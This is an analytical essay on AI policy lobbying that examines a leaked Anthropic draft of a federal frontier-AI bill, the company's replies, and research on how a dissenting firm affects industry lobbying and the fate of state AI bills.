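Safety advocates compared Anthropic's draft with the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had introduced in July, and the draft looked weak beside it. The bill itself was hardly the advocates' ideal. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported one safety group's complaint that the first version, released in June with a three-year override of state laws, did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

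*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) is the fullest criticism. The FRONTIER Act sets standards for evaluators, whereas Anthropic's draft would let them certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expected self-certified evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits.

The court procedure was also lopsided. Judges would not defer to the Commerce Department or to the evaluators. They would have to consider how a blocking order might harm the developer, its users and the public, but the draft did not require them to weigh the harm of leaving a dangerous model available.

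Both bills would override state laws on frontier AI, including SB 53, RAISE and Illinois's audit law, but not state laws on matters such as child safety. Anthropic's draft would also have stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Hashim concluded that the draft might make it legally harder than it is now to stop a dangerous model. Under the draft, the Commerce Department could never have set standards for evaluators or for safe models. Only a new act of Congress could have tightened the rules, which is strange given that Anthropic expects AI to change beyond recognition within a few years.

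He did find that Anthropic's draft improved on the FRONTIER Act in some ways. It had better provisions on developers' security, and it covered automated AI research and models that escape containment.

These terms are a problem for Sacks's argument as well as for Anthropic. A company trying to raise its rivals' costs would want licensed evaluators, demanding standards and a powerful regulator, because smaller competitors would struggle with all of them. Anthropic asked for cheap audits and a weak regulator, which would have suited its rivals equally well. The draft better supports a simpler suspicion, that Anthropic likes regulation in general but wants a light version for itself.

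Fear of the government is another possible motive. After its disputes with the Defense and Commerce Departments, Anthropic might well insist that officials go to court first. This motive is self-interested but defensive, and a sincere developer in the same position would share it. It explains the court procedure better than it explains the self-certified evaluators.

### Anthropic's reply and the promised revision

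Anthropic first defended the draft without reservation. A spokesperson told Politico that the draft represented the framework the company had published in June and contained "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on". Days later, after the backlash, Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, gave a more detailed answer, which Mowshowitz quoted at length and disputed.

Cimino wrote that the risk thresholds came directly from California law and that it was probably time to reconsider them. He promised new wording clarifying that states would keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a developer's ability to shut down a model. He defended the use of courts, arguing that the power to halt a model needs safeguards against abuse, and compared the procedure to emergency action on workplace safety. Mowshowitz replied that a workplace regulator can get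 a temporary order without first notifying the employer. He thought the government should be able to stop a model immediately and argue about it afterwards, since some mistakes with frontier AI would be permanent.

Amodei went further in December, calling the draft a quick attempt to turn the June framework into legal language. He took responsibility for the mistakes of packaging the text as a complete bill and making the preemption too broad. He wrote that he had not read the draft himself because Anthropic was not making a serious push to pass it.

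That is hard to reconcile with the spokesperson's first statement, which recommended the policies to Congress. If Amodei is right, Anthropic let legislators see its name on a federal safety bill that its chief executive had not read. Carelessness is a more forgiving explanation than cynicism, but it still reflects badly on a company that asks legislators to trust its judgement on catastrophic risk.

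He also insisted that Anthropic's private advocacy had always matched its public proposals, but the two differed on evaluators, at least. His own June essay had called for testing by a government agency or by private organisations that the government authorised and inspected.

| Issue | Public position, June 2026 | Leaked draft | Position after the leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | A government agency, or private bodies that it authorises and inspects | Register with the Commerce Department and certify themselves | States could help set standards for them |
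| Blocking a model | Government power to block, with protection against political favouritism | Only through a court that owes officials no deference | Amodei still prefers a court or a similar fixed procedure |
| State laws | Stay in force unless Congress matches Anthropic's proposal | Overridden on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting | Federal law should mainly be a minimum |

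The leak exposed a weakness in the June condition on state laws. According to Quartz, a federal law would meet the condition if it was as rigorous as Anthropic's own proposal. Anthropic could therefore lower the standard for preempting state laws by weakening its proposal, and the draft came close to doing that.

Amodei's defence of courts deserves more attention than its critics gave it. He argued in the December post that an agency with unlimited power to block models may become lax because nobody makes it follow a careful procedure, whereas one that must justify itself to a judge has to be rigorous. That could be true, but it supports judicial review in general, and judges could review a decision after a temporary halt or give some weight to the evaluators' findings. His argument does not explain why the draft required judges to consider only the harm of blocking a model.

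The most significant change concerns preemption. In December Amodei wrote that federal rules should serve mainly as a floor, leaving states free to go further, while broad associations have spent years asking Congress for a ceiling. The word "mainly" leaves Anthropic some room to retreat. If it still supports a floor when a bill comes up, it will disagree with TechNet and ITI more sharply than it did over SB 53. It will also take on some risk, since several states want stricter rules than any it now faces.

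Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reported that Amodei's proposals met a chilly reception outside Anthropic. A cynical company might welcome that, because it can safely ask for strict laws that nobody will pass. Amodei promised to lobby personally on state and federal bills in the coming months, and to support them or seek amendments depending on how well they match his principles.

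He was unsure whether Anthropic would write legislation again, and thought an informal framework that members of Congress could adapt might work better. A framework would spare the company another embarrassing leak, but it would also give outsiders less text to compare with the company's promises, unless Anthropic publishes the amendments it asks for.

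## What a divided industry does to legislation

Amodei's promise to lobby in person will matter only if legislators act differently when one developer breaks with the rest of its industry. There are three ways this could happen:

- The developer tells legislators something they did not know, such as how much a safety test costs.
- Its support gives political cover to politicians who like a bill but fear being blamed for harming the industry.
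- Its disagreement weakens an association's lobbying, or stops the association from taking a position at all.

Most of the research is about other industries, and much of it addresses the slightly different question of whether companies get more from government when they lobby together.

### What industries gain by lobbying together

The largest estimate comes from trade policy. Bombardini and Trebbi (2009), in *Competition and Political Organization*, used federal lobbying reports from 1999 to 2001 to work out what share of each American industry's spending on trade lobbying came from associations rather than individual firms. Individual firms accounted for more than 90% of this spending in roughly half of industries, and associations accounted for more than 90% in another 15 to 20%.

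Industries that relied more on associations got more protection from imports. A rise of 40 percentage points (one standard deviation) in the associations' share went with 5.4% higher tariffs and 37.7% more non-tariff barriers.

Industries with strong associations may be unusual in other ways. To account for this, Bombardini and Trebbi used differences in industries' geographic concentration, reasoning that neighbouring firms can more easily form an association. This method works only if concentration affects protection in no other way, but they acknowledge that firms clustered in one political district may also have more influence over its representative. The true effect of joint lobbying could therefore be smaller than they estimated.

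Bombardini and Trebbi suggested two reasons for the pattern but tested neither. An association's aims may be closer to the government's than a single firm's, or politicians may find an association's information more useful. The study also measured who paid for the lobbying, not whether the firms agreed. If Nvidia and Anthropic lobbied on opposite sides of the chip bills, this method would count both as individual lobbying.

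Haeder and Yackee (2015), in *Influence and the Administrative Process*, came closer to measuring disagreement. They studied the White House budget office, which reviews important regulations before agencies publish them and meets with outside groups on request. Groups lobbied on only 126 of the 1,526 final rules it reviewed between January 2005 and June 2011. Haeder and Yackee used software to compare the text of the rules before and after review. On average, about 18% of the text changed in the lobbied rules, and each additional meeting attended only by industry groups was associated with a further 2.3 percentage points of change.

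Their explanation is that officials can easily do a favour for an industry when nobody objects. When lobbyists disagree, a change that pleases one side angers the other, so officials are more likely to leave the draft alone.

The results support this only in part. A simpler measure, whether all the groups lobbying on a rule were of the same type, had no significant relationship with how much the rule changed. The study also assumed that groups of the same type wanted the same thing. If Anthropic and TechNet had been the only groups lobbying on a rule and had wanted opposite changes, the study would have recorded a consensus.

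*A Bias Towards Business?* (Yackee and Yackee, 2006), an earlier study, has a similar limitation. It analysed more than 30 federal rules and almost 1,700 public comments from 1994 to 2001. Only comments from business influenced the final rules, and they had more influence when they made up a larger share of the total. But businesses could dominate the comments on a rule and still disagree with one another.

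If Haeder and Yackee's explanation is right, a split industry helps whichever side would win if officials did nothing. In their study, that side was whoever favoured the agency's draft. In a legislature, it is usually the opponents of a bill, because a bill dies unless enough members vote for it. The chip measures were an exception, because ITI had to persuade Congress to take them out of the defence bill. Anthropic's dissent was therefore more likely to help there than on a bill that still needed a majority.

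### Why a united industry often loses

Splitting an industry achieves little if the industry had little influence when united. The political scientist Mark Smith argued this in *American Business and Political Power* (2000), which used the US Chamber of Commerce's positions to study issues that united American business between 1953 and 1996. These issues also tended to be ideological, partisan and visible to voters, so legislators paid attention to public opinion and election results. On Smith's account, an angry public is a greater threat to companies than the opponents of a united business lobby.

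Hojnacki, Marchetti and colleagues (2015), in *Assessing Business Advantage in Washington Lobbying*, reached a compatible result with a random sample of 98 policy issues from 1998 to 2002. Unopposed business interests were much more likely to get what they wanted than other unopposed advocates. But business interests usually faced opposition, and they were then less likely than citizen groups to achieve their goals.

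Unions and safety groups were supporting SB 53 long before Anthropic endorsed it, so the associations that opposed the bill already faced organised opposition. Although Anthropic was a prominent supporter, its endorsement changed the situation less than it would have on an issue with no organised support.

A dissenting developer should therefore matter most on dull questions that campaigners lack the staff or expertise to follow. If Congress passes a law on frontier models, an agency may spend months deciding who is qualified to evaluate them. A developer that argued for strict qualifications might be the only participant contradicting the associations. Anthropic might not argue for them, since its leaked draft would have let evaluators certify themselves.

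### Companies and campaigners on the same side

An endorsement also changes the mix of a bill's supporters. *When Diversity Works* (Junk, 2019) studies lobbying coalitions of unlike partners, such as business associations and campaign groups. A mixed coalition can show politicians that different parts of society agree, but it is harder to run, and the partners may damage each other's reputations.

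Across 50 issues in five European countries, *When Diversity Works* found that mixed coalitions did better on issues that drew public attention, while coalitions of similar groups did better on obscure ones.

Maraam Dwidar found nearly the opposite in American rulemaking, where coalitions had more influence when an issue attracted little attention. She studied joint comments on almost 350 federal rules proposed between 2005 and 2015. Agencies favoured recommendations from organisationally diverse coalitions, but not from bipartisan or business-dominated ones, according to the Maxwell School's *Diverse Lobbying Coalitions and Influence in Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking* (2021). In an interview with the Niskanen Center, a think tank, Dwidar gave the example of Sony working with the American Civil Liberties Union.

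The two studies may disagree because they cover different decision makers. An elected politician gains from visible agreement when voters are watching, while an agency official may value a compromise that quietly settles a technical dispute. Both results are encouraging for a developer that joins campaigners, but they don't establish which forum it should choose.

SB 53's supporters were diverse in this sense, while its opponents were almost all business groups. But the supporters had not necessarily negotiated a common position, as a coalition would. The reaction to Anthropic's leaked bill also shows the reputational risk that Junk describes. A safety group that had campaigned with the company might have had to explain a draft it considered too weak.

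### What a developer can tell legislators

A developer knows things about its own models that an association's staff do not, such as how long a test takes and what it finds. This knowledge is especially useful for rebutting sweeping claims. If an association says no company could comply with a disclosure rule, one developer that already complies disproves the claim. Amodei's remark that Anthropic already made the disclosures in SB 53 was evidence against that kind of claim. But it could not show that the rule would be cheap for everyone, because another company might have to build from nothing what Anthropic already had.

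Companies often supply less evidence than one might expect. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) examined 2,664 public comments on 40 federal requests for views on AI. They used language models to extract the sources each comment cited, then compared types of commenter, controlling for comment length.

| Sources cited | Associations and coalitions compared with companies |
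|---|---|
| All sources | 1.67 times as many |
| Legal sources | 3.33 times as many |
| Government documents | 2.29 times as many |
| Research articles | No significant difference |

Tran and colleagues suggest that companies and their associations divide the work, with the associations making the legal case. A developer that dissents may therefore face an opponent with better-documented arguments. It could respond by publishing test results and costs, which an association would find hard to match.

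The study counted citations without recording what position each comment took or whether it influenced anyone. A short comment with unpublished test data could be more useful than a long one with fifty links. Tran and colleagues cite a survey of 115 former environmental regulators, who said they valued comments with data and technical recommendations.

Officials may acknowledge a comment without acting on it. A study by Alexander Love covered 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. About two-thirds of the agencies' references to public comments came with no change to the binding text. Love thought that agencies acknowledge comments partly to protect their decisions in court. Likewise, a committee analysis that lists Anthropic among a bill's supporters does not prove that Anthropic persuaded anyone.

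SB 1047 provides the clearest evidence that Anthropic influenced a bill's text, because legislators adopted several of the changes it requested. Other companies had objected to some of the same provisions, so Anthropic may not be solely responsible for the changes. But its influence came from withholding support until the bill changed, and a developer that supports a bill from the start has less to bargain with. TechNet used a similar tactic when it opposed SB 53 unless amended.

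### Political cover and who needs it

A governor who signs an AI law can expect critics to say it will drive companies out of the state. That charge is easier to answer when a leading developer supports the law. But this political cover is useful only to undecided politicians whose decisions affect the result.

In a hypothetical chamber of 80 members, a bill needs 41 votes to pass and has 36 firm ones. Ten undecided members each have a 40% chance of voting for it. If they decide independently, the bill has a 37% chance of passing. If a developer's endorsement raises each undecided member's chance to 50%, the bill's chance rises to 62%. The endorsement would not change the result if the bill already had 41 firm votes, or if it had only 30, because it would then fail even if all ten voted for it.

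SB 53 was much closer to the case with 41 firm votes, so Newsom was the main person who might have needed political cover. His experts' report probably gave him better cover than a company's support could, since nobody could accuse him of favouring a single developer for following the report.

Governor Newsom had no such report in 2024, when political cover from a developer would have been more useful. Amodei's hesitant letter on SB 1047 gave him very little. The letter wasn't enough to prevent a veto, but that doesn't tell us whether firm support would have been.

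Amodei's account of the two California bills suggests that sponsors care more about turning an opponent neutral than about pleasing a company that already supports them. If so, the sponsor gained more from OpenAI's neutrality than from Anthropic's enthusiastic support.

California removed independent audits from SB 53, apparently with input from OpenAI, while Illinois kept them in SB 315, which OpenAI endorsed. OpenAI's support for SB 315 was more surprising than Anthropic's, so legislators worried about the industry's reaction could learn more from it. The comparison is loose because the two states have different politics, SB 315 had broad support anyway, and Anthropic had not asked California to restore the audits.

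Dissent can also lose its effect with repetition. Wiener said he never had to wonder where Anthropic stood on safety. He meant it as praise, but an endorsement that everyone expects gives an undecided legislator little reason to reconsider.

### Whether associations fall quiet

Disagreement among members can also silence an association on trade policy. In *New Trade, New Politics* (2016), Mary Anne Madeira examined trade in which countries exchange similar products, such as cars for cars. This trade helps some firms in an industry and hurts others, so members of the same association want opposite policies. She argued that associations then struggle to lobby on trade, and companies lobby alone or form temporary coalitions instead.

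The broad technology associations have mostly kept lobbying when their members disagreed. TechNet lobbied on SB 53 although Anthropic disagreed, and ITI opposed the chip bills while Anthropic was a member and gave no sign of stopping after it left. Drahos found that the oil industry's associations also kept backing deregulation when twelve large companies broke with them on methane.

Anthropic was usually the only frontier developer to dissent, which may be why the associations kept their positions. An association can ignore one large member more easily than it can choose between two equal groups. TechNet's conduct on Illinois SB 315 would be a good test, because OpenAI and Anthropic had both joined TechNet and both endorsed the bill. If TechNet opposed SB 53 but not SB 315, its members' views would be a plausible reason.

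The open-weights letter may be another case. Neither TechNet nor ITI signed it, at a time when Anthropic disagreed with most of the companies that did. But the organisers may have wanted only companies to sign, in which case nothing can be inferred from the associations' absence.

A bill would still face opposition if the association stayed silent. Nvidia ran its own expensive campaign to keep selling chips to China, and OpenAI and Google separately wrote to Massachusetts legislators. The association's silence would still help a safety-focused developer, because opponents who write in their own names have to answer for what they ask. If Bombardini and Trebbi's result applies beyond trade, companies that lobby alone may also get less for their money.

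### What the record of AI bills can show

Bills have failed with a developer's support and advanced without it.

| Measure | Developers for and against | Result | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (2024) | Elon Musk of xAI for, Anthropic cautiously favourable, OpenAI against | Vetoed | Strict duties based on model size |
| New York RAISE Act, first version (2025) | Anthropic's co-founder criticised it | Passed the legislature; the governor signed a weaker version | The governor's own negotiations |
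| California SB 53 (2025) | Anthropic for | Signed | Narrower bill, expert report |
| Illinois SB 3444 (2026) | OpenAI for, Anthropic against | No sign that it passed | Reluctance to shield companies from lawsuits |
| Illinois SB 315 (2026) | Anthropic and OpenAI for | Signed | Broad support, California's example |
| Chip measures (2026) | Anthropic for | Due to go into the defence bill | The Nvidia scandal |

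The two California bills make the best comparison because they had the same sponsor, went to the same governor and faced opposition from TechNet. Anthropic supported the second bill more firmly, and it became law. But Anthropic did so largely because the bill asked for less, which also gave Newsom a reason to find it more acceptable. The narrower text could have led to both the endorsement and the signature, even if the endorsement had no effect on Newsom's decision.

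Sacks, Wiener and Amodei have all said that Anthropic matters, but each had a reason to say so. Blaming Anthropic for state laws helped Sacks present those laws as one company's scheme, Wiener needed its support, and Amodei was describing his own company's record. Albergotti, who had no bill to promote, expected Anthropic's lobbying against the federal moratorium to make little difference, and the Senate's 99–1 vote was too lopsided to attribute to any single company's influence.

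Even a perfect pattern in so few cases would be weak evidence. If three of six bills passed, a developer that chose three to support at random would match the results perfectly one time in 20, even if its support had no effect. The real record is much less consistent, and the cases are not independent, since SB 53 grew out of SB 1047's failure and Illinois partly copied California.

Developers do not choose which bills to endorse at random either. If a developer endorsed only bills with an 80% chance of passing and ignored those with a 40% chance, its bills would pass twice as often as the others even if legislators never read its letters. Anthropic's late endorsement of SB 53 closely fits this pattern.

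There is fair evidence that Anthropic has changed the wording of bills, but little that it has changed whether they passed. It may have affected the outcome on SB 315 or the chip measures, but other factors better explain each result. Its dissent could still be sincere, because a company can sincerely support a bill that would have passed anyway.

Massachusetts may provide better evidence because the leading developers disagree openly there. If legislators keep the requirement for evaluations every four months, negotiators' accounts could show whether Anthropic's support helped. If they replace it with annual audits on the Illinois model, OpenAI's letters will look more influential than Anthropic's endorsement.
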